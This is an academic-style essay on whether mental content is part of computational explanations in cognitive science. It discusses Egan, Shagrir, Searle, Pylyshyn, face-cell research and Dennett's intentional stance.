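1. If content explains behaviour in the way this view supposes, then it is part of what makes a state the kind of state it is, and some naturalistic relation fixes it. A relation is naturalistic if we can describe it without using notions such as meaning or aboutness.
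2. The contents that theorists assign, such as "edge", are not part of what makes a state the kind of state it is.
3. No naturalistic relation fixes them.

She concludes that these contents, which she calls cognitive contents, do not belong to the part of the theory that explains.

The filter supports the second premise, because Marr identifies it by its mathematical function, which stays the same when the cognitive content changes. Egan adds an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. In an exact duplicate on another planet, the same states correlate with shadows, because light behaves differently there, and tracking shadows helps its owner to see. The two mechanisms compute the same function in the same way, so they are the same under a computational theory, although we would say that one represents edges and the other shadows.

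For the third premise, she considers the state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap at passing flies. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all normally accompany that state, as do earlier and later steps in the causal chain between the fly and the frog's brain. Egan discusses the frog with a reader in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book. She answers that a theorist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

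The three premises alone do not show that content is dispensable, since a theory might be unable to explain anything without it. Egan therefore has to show that what remains is enough. In her view, the theory proper has three parts:

- **The mathematical function** that the mechanism computes.
- **The mechanism**: the vehicles, the algorithm that operates on them, and how neurons realise both.
- **The ecological component**: facts about the organism's normal environment that explain why computing this function helps there.

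For Marr's filter, one of those facts is that sharp changes in brightness that appear in the same place at several degrees of blurring usually come from something physically significant, such as the boundary of an object. Given that fact, we can explain why the filter helps an animal to see without saying that any of the filter's states represents an edge.

Everything else that theorists say about content belongs to what Egan calls the gloss, and she gives it several uses. People want to know how animals see where things are, and already describe seeing as representing, so the gloss shows that the theory has explained what they asked about. The gloss also lets us distinguish success from error. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that edges normally produce. The filter has computed its usual function correctly, but we say it has mistaken the shadow for an edge. Finally, the gloss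 helps theorists keep track of what is happening at each stage of a long process. If a state has too many external causes, they may say it represents a feature of the image rather than of the world.

Egan suggests that the choice of gloss depends partly on who will read it. She imagines a publisher who wants one textbook on Visua for both planets. Its author invents the term "edgedow", which covers both edges and shadows, and says that the mechanism represents edgedows everywhere. Sales on Earth collapse because readers there need an appendix to learn how edgedows help them see.

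Chomsky went further in 1995, claiming that the theory of vision has no place for any notion of content and that phrases like "representation of an edge" are only an informal way of presenting it. Egan agrees that such phrases are informal but thinks Chomsky underestimates their role. In her view, without some account of what the states represent, it is unclear how the theory connects to the ability it is meant to explain.

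### Do the premises hold?

Egan's critics attack both of her claims about content. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that a theorist's inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not mean that they represent nothing, or that their content is up to us. The mechanism's workings and surroundings rule out most candidates. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the frog example that all contents are equally legitimate. It is a weaker reply to Egan's narrower claim, because several candidates may remain, and she needs only that no natural fact determines which of them is correct.

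Orlandi's other objection is harder to answer. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. Similarly, even if the eye and the ear contain filters that compute the same function, their states may not be of the same kind. If we classify states by what they are for, the two filters' states differ, and content may be part of the difference. Egan can reply that Marr himself treated the mathematical description as the important one. That is evidence of how one influential theorist classified one mechanism, but we would need many more examples to show that cognitive science as a whole classifies states that way.

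The reader who commented on Egan's summary also objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the theory seems to depend on interpretation from the beginning. Egan accepts that scientists use content to describe what they want to explain, but denies that their explanation must therefore use it too. Her general point is sound. For example, an explanation of why a joke is funny can cite surprise and timing without being funny itself.

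Egan's example of reaching for a cup is the clearest test of whether the theory proper is enough. On a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain works out where the hand and the cup are and subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the cup at (30, 20), the hand must move by (20, 15). A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and some buried treasure relative to his home port could set his course by the same subtraction. If the brain gets (25, 15) instead, the hand overshoots, and Egan thinks the miscalculation explains why.

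In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin (2024) objects that a mistake about numbers explains the overshoot only if the numbers represent something relevant to the task. Getting the square root of 75 wrong does not explain why someone missed a cup, unless 75 is, say, an estimate of how far away it was. The ecological component is supposed to fill this gap by identifying an internal state that normally varies with the cup's distance. The rest of the theory explains how that state guides the hand. Egan regards this as a complete explanation that leaves content out. But a critic could fairly say that a state that varies with distance and helps the system reach the right distance is what most people mean by a representation of distance.

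Facchin also argues that mathematical contents fail to explain a kind of error made by image classifiers, neural networks that scientists use as models of human vision. A change to a picture that people cannot see may lead a network to mislabel it with great confidence. The same altered picture often fools other networks in the same way, although the numbers stored in their connections differ. Facchin concludes that shared mathematical contents cannot explain the shared error, and notes that some proposed explanations appeal to what the networks represent. One is that the networks do not distinguish looking like a tiger, as a plush toy does, from appearing to be a real tiger. But networks that make the same mistakes do share something mathematical, since they assign the same labels to the same pictures. They may also share properties of the overall function that nobody can read off individual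 connections.

### Does syntax depend on an observer?

Stich and Egan assume that a system has its formal or computational structure whether or not anyone describes it. Searle denies this. In 1980 he had argued that syntax is not sufficient for meaning, since someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding a word of Chinese. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he adds that physics is not sufficient for syntax, because a voltage is a "1" only if someone treats it as one. On the standard definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

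A stone falls a distance of ½*gt*² in time *t*, whether or not anyone is watching. Someone with a stopwatch can use this to measure a cliff. If the stone takes two seconds to land, the cliff is about 20 metres high. According to Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, the stone computes the height only relative to the person using it, and the same is true of an ordinary computer. He thinks explanations like Marr's therefore face a dilemma. If the brain computes only relative to an outside observer, the computation cannot explain how the brain works. If it computes independently of any observer, something inside it must be doing the interpreting, which brings back the homunculus.

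The usual reply is that running a program requires the right causal structure. The three-wire adder would have given a different output given different inputs, and we can predict that output from the program. The wall fails this test because no one can type a letter into it and get the response that WordStar would give. Searle concedes that a stricter definition of this kind can probably exclude the wall. But he thinks the deeper problem remains, because someone still has to assign computational roles to the physical states.

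An observer has to decide which voltage to call "1", but the adder's wires affect one another in the same pattern whatever the choice, and that pattern is enough to explain which voltages come out. Searle's argument is therefore more damaging to the claim that the brain contains symbols than to the claim that it has a causal organisation that mathematics can describe. He also thinks that psychology needs content, though it could do without syntax. In his view, beliefs and desires are about things independently of any observer.

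Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, doubts the computational description for a different reason. Marr's formula is an idealisation that assumes unlimited precision and leaves out the randomness in real systems. Kirchhoff concludes that we should be no more realist about computational vehicles than Egan is about cognitive content. Egan maintains that some physical systems literally compute. Electronic calculators are noisy too, yet few people would deny that they add.

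### Mathematical contents

Egan excludes content about edges from the theory proper but keeps content about numbers. She says that the filter's inputs and outputs represent the arguments and values of a mathematical function, and that they have these mathematical contents essentially. Facchin argues that mathematical contents have the same problems that led Egan to exclude the other contents.

One of his examples is a device with two inputs, each of which can be in state @ or state #.

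| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| @ | @ | @ |
| @ | # | # |
| # | @ | # |
| # | # | # |

If @ means "true" and # means "false", the device computes "and", since its output is true only when both inputs are. If we swap the meanings, it computes "or". Connecting it to other devices doesn't settle which function it computes, because we can swap the meanings throughout the system. The same problem arises for arithmetic. A device that adds 7 and 9 to get 16 also maps the seventh and ninth US presidents, Jackson and Harrison, to the sixteenth, Lincoln.

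If a mapping is enough to give a state its mathematical content, that content is naturalistic but indeterminate, like the frog's. If more is needed, Egan has to say what, and the usual candidates don't help. Numbers don't cause anything in the brain, so a causal relation can't connect a neuron to the number 7. She also can't treat the problem as harmless, as she does with edges, because mathematical contents are part of the theory proper.

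Egan has a general answer, though she does not address it to Facchin by name. She says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". In her view, saying that they do just follows from describing the mechanism as computing a certain function, and that description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind the ability. Her book compares this to measurement. As Orlandi explains the comparison, we can say that something has a mass of seven grams without supposing it has some special relation to the number seven. The number is useful because relations between numbers match relations between masses.

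On this account, nobody needs to find a natural relation between neurons and numbers, and choosing whether to describe a device as computing "and" or "or" may be like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But Orlandi wonders whether something so thin should be called "content". The account also fits badly with Egan's earlier claim that the mathematical function makes a device the kind of device it is, because it is hard to see how either "and" or "or" could do that if both describe the device equally well. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, notes that Egan has yet to give her view of such cases.

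The simplest option is to give up mathematical contents as well. In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer argues that computation is the manipulation of symbols by rules, and that what the symbols mean is a separate matter. Some machines only check whether a string of symbols is grammatical, and they work without anyone interpreting the string. When a machine could be computing either "and" or "or", Schweizer sees no further fact about which one it computes, because the rules fix the computation completely. He takes the same view of the brain, where he says "it's pure syntax all the way down" to the physical mechanism.

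This is the strongest version of the case against content, and it avoids Facchin's objection because it assigns no contents that could be indeterminate. With such a theory, however, we could predict every output of a device, including that two @s produce an @, but we couldn't say that the device has drawn a valid conclusion or got a sum right.

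## What might content explain that a purely formal theory leaves out?

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argues in *What is Cognitive Science?* that without content we could not even predict what people will do. A commuter would take her umbrella whether she heard the forecast or saw the clouds, and Pylyshyn thinks the only thing such cases have in common is what the person comes to believe, in this example that it will rain.

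### Different signals, same behaviour

Pylyshyn asks why an audience has turned up to hear him lecture. They came because they believed he would be speaking there. If they had learned of a bomb scare in the building, they would have stayed away, however they found out. One might hear an alarm, another read a notice in Spanish, and a third get a phone call from a friend. These signals differ physically, and the notice resembles a parking notice much more than it resembles an alarm, but each leads someone to believe that the building is dangerous.

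Behaviourists relied on the same fact when they recruited volunteers. They put up posters promising money to anyone who came to a certain room at a certain time, and any wording with that meaning would have worked. So they used the meaning of a sentence to predict who would turn up, while denying that meaning had any place in predicting behaviour.

Pylyshyn, like Fodor, holds that the form of the brain's symbols drives behaviour, not their meaning. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, and a grail that doesn't exist can't cause anything. But Pylyshyn also distinguishes three levels of explanation. If a computer model of the economy makes a wrong forecast, the reason might be a power failure, a bug in the program or a mistake about economics. Similarly, we need biology to explain why alcohol slows people's reactions, but we need to know what a group of people believed to explain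 why they all left a building.

Stich's theory suggests the reply that the alarm, the notice and the phone call might all produce an internal state with the same form, which sends people to the exit. If so, the shared form explains what the cases have in common, and we don't need the content. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, attributes to Pylyshyn himself the principle that we should do without content whenever we can do so without losing explanatory power.

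The reply works for one person. To explain why a hundred people left, however, a formal theorist must assume that the belief has the same form in all of them, and nobody knows whether it does. If English and Spanish speakers store the belief in different codes, she has to explain each departure separately. She could instead group the states by what causes them and what they cause, but the list of causes has no end. Suppose the lecturer tells his audience that he will put his hat on the desk if there is a bomb. They will then leave when they see the hat, which belongs on the list because of what it now means to them. So Pylyshyn's argument is decisive against theories that mention only physical signals, but how strong it is against a theory of internal forms depends on how much those forms differ between people.

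### A device that computes both AND and OR

Pylyshyn assumes that a system's physical states determine which symbols it contains, but Shagrir argues in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that they may not. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage counts as low if it is under 2.5, middle if between 2.5 and 5, and high if over 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

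Suppose we count high as 1 and low as 0. We still have to decide what to do with middle.

| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
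| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The gate has both structures at once, and nothing inside it makes either the right one.

A computational theory of vision nevertheless gives only one structure for each task. Suppose part of Mary's visual system and the same part of Paul's both compute depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. One of Mary's neurons has three stable levels of activity, so that part of her brain also has a second structure that Paul's lacks. Vision scientists would ignore this and give the same theory for both people. They could hardly generalise across people if they had to list every structure in every brain.

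Shagrir concludes that something other than physical structure must determine which computation the gate performs, and he argues by elimination that it is content. Suppose that green objects produce low or middle voltages in the gate's inputs and red objects produce high ones. Then low and middle voltages belong together, and the gate computes AND. If green objects produce only low voltages and red objects produce middle or high ones, it computes OR. He adds that it matters only which voltages stand for things of the same class, not whether those things are colours or shapes. So even if he is right, a theory of the computation need not refer to particular contents such as green.

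In a later exchange with Egan, Shagrir uses a simpler gate that works like Facchin's device, with low and high voltages in place of @ and #. He connects it to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In one set-up, a touch sends a high voltage to the gate and a high output moves the arm, so a touch on either side is enough. In the other, a touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so the arm moves only if something touches both sides. The gate is the same in both set-ups, but Shagrir says that OR explains the movement in the first and AND in the second, because the voltages represent different things.

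Egan disagrees in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, saying that the difference is causal. Once we know which voltage each sensor sends and how the gate responds, we can explain the arm's movements without saying that any voltage represents pressure. We may also describe the voltages as representing pressure, but that description is a gloss.

Egan is right about the arm, since the wiring explains everything it does. But her reply makes it harder to say what the gate computes. She had argued that Marr's filter computes the same function in an eye, in an ear or in a vat. If the gate computes OR or AND depending on the wiring around it, Egan would have to explain why the filter's function doesn't also depend on its surroundings. She could say that the gate responds to voltages in the same way whatever the wiring. But then, as Shagrir points out, "AND" and "OR" are also a gloss, and she wanted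 to keep mathematical functions in the theory proper. He also notes that some philosophers appeal to the environment to determine what a device computes, without mentioning content. His cases therefore show that we may need facts from outside a device to say what it computes, but not that those facts have to be about meaning.

A neuroscientist must also find the relevant states. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe how experimenters look for brain activity that varies with something they control, such as the appearance of a cue. They provisionally treat the activity as representing the cue, then revise their view of which activity does the representing and what it represents as results come in. They may decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters more than their rate, or that they should study a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that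 content belongs in the theory proper, because scientists could not identify vehicles without it. But they concede that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, and Egan's claim is about what such a theory needs.

### Face cells in monkeys

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to belong in the theory proper: it must help make a state the kind of state it is, and a natural relation must fix it. He argues that the content attributed in a study of face recognition meets both.

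In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) used photographs of 200 faces and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand. The positions of the landmarks defined what they called the face's shape. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks matched the average positions, and they called the remaining differences, such as skin texture, appearance. A statistical method reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each, so 50 numbers described each face. They created 2,000 new faces by choosing sets of these numbers at random.

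They showed these faces to two macaque monkeys while recording from 205 cells in brain regions that respond strongly to faces. 106 of the cells were in the middle of the face-processing system, and 99 were further forward, in a region called AM. On average, a cell responded to about six of the 50 dimensions. Most of the middle cells were more sensitive to shape, and most of the AM cells were more sensitive to appearance.

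To a good approximation, a cell's firing rate depended on the dot product of two lists of numbers, the face's value on each dimension and the cell's sensitivity to each dimension. A dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For example, with only two dimensions, a face with values (2, 5) and a cell with sensitivities (3, 0) would give 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6. A face with values (2, −4) would also give 6. On this model, very different faces should sometimes produce the same response in a cell. Chang and Tsao designed such faces for individual cells and found that the responses were nearly identical.

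They could also work out which face was shown from the cells' responses. They fitted an equation to the responses to 1,999 faces, then applied it to the responses to the remaining face. Using all 205 cells, they could pick out the right face from a set of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

Heemskerk points out that both groups of cells compute a dot product, yet Chang and Tsao treat them as different kinds of cell because one group represents shape and the other appearance. Location can't distinguish the groups, since each region contains both kinds. He concludes that content is part of what makes these states the kinds of state they are.

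He also thinks that a natural relation fixes the content, because a cell can represent only what the brain can detect and later stages of processing can recover from the cell. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second when the animal sees green and 100 times a second when it sees blue. If the neurons it connects to treat every rate above 50 as 50, an experimenter could use the firing rate to tell the colours apart, but the animal could not. The neuron would then not represent the difference between green and blue to the animal, even if the experimenter found that difference useful. Heemskerk agrees with Egan that calling these states representations of faces is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but not "face".

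Egan could reply that the two groups of cells compute different functions. Taking a dot product with one list of sensitivities is different from taking it with another, just as adding 2 is different from adding 3. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines which numbers are on a cell's list, because they come from its responses to features of real faces. That is true, but Egan puts facts of this kind in the ecological component of a theory.

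His argument that a change in content would change the system has a similar problem. He imagines that all faces become flat, like a mannequin's, but each emits its own sound, and that the cells come to represent sound instead of shape. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them in a new way, in which case, he says, the mathematical function must change. But then Egan can explain the difference by the change in function. To show that content matters in its own right, he would need a case in which the content changes and the function does not.

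### Does the monkey's brain use what the cells represent?

The 75% figure measures how well an equation performed, rather than how well a monkey did. Chang and Tsao recorded the cells one after another and pooled results from two animals, so no single brain ever had this exact set of signals. They suggest that the brain may recover faces by a similar method, but Heemskerk concedes that this needs further testing. He cites research in which only some of the information experimenters could extract from brain activity was related to behaviour.

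In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) argue that researchers can use an equation to identify faces from the activity of cells that play no important part in recognising them. Different spoken words probably produce different patterns of activity in a monkey's auditory cortex, and we might be able to reconstruct the words from these, but that would not show how humans understand language. They also cite a study of monkeys with damage on both sides of the brain to an area that contains many face cells. The monkeys became much worse at judging where someone was looking, but only slightly worse at recognising individual faces.

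Some causal evidence on the other side comes from earlier work cited in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026), in which stimulating face-selective regions distorted how faces looked but not how other objects looked. So activity there affects perception, but this does not show whether later stages of processing use the dimensions that Chang and Tsao measured.

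The same paper, from Tsao's laboratory, makes that question harder to answer. The researchers recorded face cells in three monkeys and found that the cells at first respond in a way that helps distinguish faces from other objects. About 100 milliseconds after a face appears, they switch to a code that is better for telling one face from another. In the middle region, 62% of the cells reversed their sensitivity to the main dimensions that separate faces from objects. So a cell's sensitivities are not fixed, and a brain area that used its signals would have to treat the same firing rate differently from one moment to the next.

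For now, the face cells are good evidence that scientists can say precisely what brain activity correlates with, but weaker evidence that the monkey recognises faces because of those correlations.

### Success and failure

Even a complete account of how the brain produces a movement would not explain why the movement achieved anything. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. Suppose a scrub jay hides food under a bush, returns the next day and finds it. The following week it hides food there again, but a rival moves it and the jay finds nothing. The jay's internal states could have had the same form on both return flights, so a purely formal theory would explain the flights in the same way. To explain why the jay found the food only the first time, we have to compare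 where the food was with where the jay represented it as being.

Egan thinks the theory proper already explains this. The jay has an internal state that normally varies with the location of its food, and the rival disrupted that relation. We can say so without calling the state incorrect.

Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* opposes Egan's kind of view, but one of its examples shows why this reply is attractive. A toad will snap at almost any long object of the right size that moves lengthwise, including a strip of cardboard. The toad's internal state misrepresents the cardboard if it represents food, but is correct if it represents something that moves like a worm. The toad goes hungry either way. We can explain its failure without choosing between these contents, since a state that normally leads the toad to food has led it to cardboard instead.

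Shea would choose between them by asking which correlation most directly explains the animal's past success. That seems to favour food, since catching something that moved like a worm fed a toad only if the thing was edible. But this method finds the explanatory correlation first and then uses it to assign content, and Egan can accept the correlation without the content. Content adds generality by grouping together cases that have different physical causes, as with the audience that left the building. A jay may go hungry because of a thief, a damaged memory or a fallen landmark, and "it was wrong about where the food was" covers all three.

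In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that Marr's theory of vision depends on content too. Marr wanted to explain how we see the world from flat images on the retina, although indefinitely many arrangements of solid objects could produce the same image. Pylyshyn (1988) explains in *Rules and Representations* that the visual system usually settles on the right arrangement because it works as though it assumed certain facts about the world, such as that light usually comes from above and that the distance to surfaces changes gradually across most of an image. Without such facts, Marr could not explain why vision is reliable. Burge held that the theory classifies visual states partly by what they represent, and that a change in content could therefore change which computation a visual system performs.

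Marr's theory is partly about the environment, but a theory can mention the environment without implying that anything represents it. A biologist who explains why fish are streamlined has to mention water, though a fish's shape does not represent water. Pylyshyn says nobody believes that the visual system explicitly represents Marr's assumptions about the environment, since they are built into the way the system works. Even Shagrir, who agrees with Burge that content affects what a system computes, thinks Burge's arguments for this are flawed. Burge assumes that a visual system's formal structure is the same in every setting, whereas Shagrir's example of a gate suggests that content may help determine which structure counts.

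### Content for some processes but not others

Pylyshyn contrasts early vision with the later stages of perception, which he compares to Sherlock Holmes examining a crime scene. Holmes interprets each clue in light of his beliefs about the crime and how criminals think. A footprint might point to the gardener until Holmes learns that someone stole the gardener's boots.

Knoll uses a distinction of this kind to argue that only some mental processes need content. Early vision is largely encapsulated, meaning that most of a person's beliefs do not affect it. Marr's filter responds the same way to a sudden change in brightness whether or not the viewer thinks there is an edge there. We can therefore identify the filter's states by their place in the process, without attributing content to them.

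By contrast, no fixed list of causes and effects identifies the commuter's belief that it will rain, because almost anything else she learns could change what causes the belief or what it causes. She might form it because of a newspaper forecast and abandon it when she notices that the paper is a week old. It might lead her to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or leave the garden unwatered. Knoll argues that we need content to classify states of this kind, and to say what would happen if the person's other beliefs were different. Knoll argues that the system that processes the sounds of a language also needs content, because it is open to this kind of revision even though it is specialised. So the division is not simply between perception and thought, or between specialised and general systems.

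A formal theorist can reply that the belief might keep the same form while its causes and effects change, just as a printed word keeps its shape when readers react to it differently. Sameness of form would be enough to track one belief in one person. But to say that two commuters both expect rain, we have to match a state in one brain with a state in the other. If the states differ in form, we need another way to match them. We can't match them exactly by their causes and effects, because the two people differ in their other beliefs, so the obvious alternative is to match them by content. The case for content is therefore stronger for beliefs than for edge detectors.

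Neander gives another reason to treat people's beliefs and aims separately from the states of an edge detector. On a view like Egan's, the right way to describe a brain state's content depends partly on what scientists are trying to explain. But the aim of explaining vision is itself a mental state with content. If that content is also only a gloss, we need to know whose aims determine it. Neander accepts that someone could treat the content of brain processes as a gloss while holding that whole people really have beliefs and aims, but they would then have to explain what those beliefs and aims are.

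## What does the intentional stance claim about beliefs and desires?

Dennett offers the best-known account of belief that doesn't start from brain states. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes two opposing views. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. Observers can guess from the symptoms, but the state of the person's body settles whether they are right. On the second, having a belief is like having style or talent, and the answer depends partly on the judge's interests. Dennett thinks both views are partly right. Whether the commuter believes that it will rain is an objective fact, but we can discover it only by treating her as a rational agent and seeing how well this predicts what she does.

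### One move, three predictions

Dennett's usual illustration is a chess-playing computer (Stich 2011, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*). Suppose it could take your knight, but you would then take its rook. You can predict its move in three ways.

From the physical stance, you would measure the electrical state of every component, apply the laws of physics and work out what will appear on the screen. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation.

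From the design stance, you predict that the computer will do what it was designed to do, assuming nothing is broken. Suppose its program evaluates each possible move and your best reply, counting a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5. It scores taking the knight as 3 − 5 = −2 and a quiet move as 0, so you predict the quiet move. You don't need to know what the chips are made of, just as you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

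The intentional stance lets you ignore the program as well. You assume that the computer wants to win and knows that taking the knight would lose it a rook, so you predict that it will leave the knight alone.

Leaving out detail makes a prediction quicker but riskier. If the program ignored your replies, it would score the capture as +3 and take the knight. You could predict this blunder from the design stance, but not from the intentional stance. If a chip overheated, you might need the physical stance to predict the move. Even when the intentional stance doesn't yield a single move, it narrows the options. Dennett estimates that in a typical position only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

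Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that Dennett often describes the design stance as working out what the designers intended, which means taking the intentional stance towards them. But someone who uses an old iron as a doorstop can predict how well it will hold the door without thinking about its designer. Vermaas and colleagues propose distinguishing two design stances, only one of which involves a designer's intentions.

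### What a system ought to believe

Dennett says that to use the intentional strategy, you first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, you work out what it ought to do to get what it wants if its beliefs are true, and predict that it will do that.

His main rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The commuter heard the forecast and cares about staying dry, so she believes that it will rain. She could also have learned what proportion of the passengers on her train wear glasses, but she probably has no belief about that. For desires, you start with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then add desires for whatever the person thinks will best satisfy them.

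False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he has the true beliefs that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard from the stool. The intentional stance also involves starting with the assumption that a person is perfectly rational and revising downwards where necessary. Stich and others dispute this assumption.

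Dennett claims that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. A system believes that it will rain if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that having a belief consists in being best interpreted as having it.

The claim seems to attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and invented the beliefs to fit. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, adds that no single successful prediction counts for much. With people, we can make as many new predictions as we like, and most of them come true.

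Representationalism about attitudes holds that to have a belief is to have an internal state with the belief's content and the right causal role. Dennett reverses this order of explanation, holding that an internal state can count as a representation only because it helps regulate behaviour that the intentional strategy predicts. He expected some version of Fodor's language of thought to prove correct, because he could not see how else a finite brain could hold so many beliefs and keep learning new ones. But he regarded this as a hypothesis about how brains produce that behaviour, and thought people would still be believers if it were false.

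### What evidence may an interpreter use?

Other philosophers had already asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch, a task they called radical interpretation. In Davidson's version, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter does not understand the speaker's language. She can't start with detailed information about his beliefs and intentions, because she would already have to understand him to get it. She has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together, from what he says and does and the circumstances.

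Suppose a speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining. But one dry day he says it while a neighbour is hosing the roof. Either he wrongly thinks it is raining, or the sentence means that water is falling. Davidson's interpreter makes progress by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings, and by looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything he says.

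Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more to work with. She wants to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and she may use every physical fact about him, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history and what causally depends on what. She looks for attitudes that make his behaviour rational and that we would have had in his place. In practice, she begins with Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has had over his life, much as Davidson's interpreter does. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind.

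The difference in evidence matters if two people would behave identically in every situation but have very different brains. Lewis's interpreter could tell them apart and Davidson's could not, but even Lewis's would need a reason to think that the difference in their brains affects what they believe. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) agrees with Davidson that the pattern an interpreter looks for is in observable behaviour.

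### What the Martian misses

Robert Nozick objected that beings much cleverer than us might not need the intentional stance. Suppose that Martians could predict everything we do by calculating the motions of particles. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. It might then seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures who can't do those calculations.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by phone, and they predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the broker could have used other words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. A Martian who doesn't see what these events have in common has missed a real pattern.

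Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the phone and says, in effect, "You're coming home within the hour with your boss? Pick up some wine." The human overhears her and predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working out how the car will slow down at each junction and why the driver will get back in after visiting the shop. If the Martian knows nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success will look like magic to him.

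Dennett grants that a longer list could set out every physical condition under which a car would arrive, and a critic could say that this list is all the Martian needs. But Dennett points out that physicists could in principle replace "herbivore" with a similar list, and nobody concludes that there are no herbivores. Even with the list, the Martian couldn't explain why so many different physical conditions lead to the same result.

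### Bars in a field of dots

*Real Patterns* makes the idea of a pattern more precise. Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, producing five black bars, but also changed some dots at random. It changed 1% of the dots in the clearest picture, 10% in another, 25% in two others, 33% in a fifth and 50% in the last.

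One way to transmit such a picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. For the clearest picture, a much shorter message is enough: "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data that uses the pattern, includes the errors and is still shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

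Information theory tells us how much noise the bars can survive. Giving the number of each wrong dot takes ten bits per dot, so with ninety wrong dots this method already saves nothing. A more efficient code exists. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best code needs on average this many bits to specify the errors:

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| Dots changed | Wrong dots (average) | Bits to specify the errors |
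|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits. With 33% noise, the description is still shorter than the full list, but with 50% noise it is slightly longer. By Dennett's standard, the 50% picture therefore contains no bars, even though the same program made it.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the way that the bars are. They give a compact description of what someone does, and the mornings when the commuter forgets her umbrella are exceptions to it, like the wrong dots. This is a good answer to Nozick, because a short description exists whether or not a Martian needs it. But the comparison is still an analogy, since nobody has measured how many bits we save by describing a person's behaviour in terms of beliefs. The only evidence that the pattern is real is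 that predictions based on beliefs and desires work so well.

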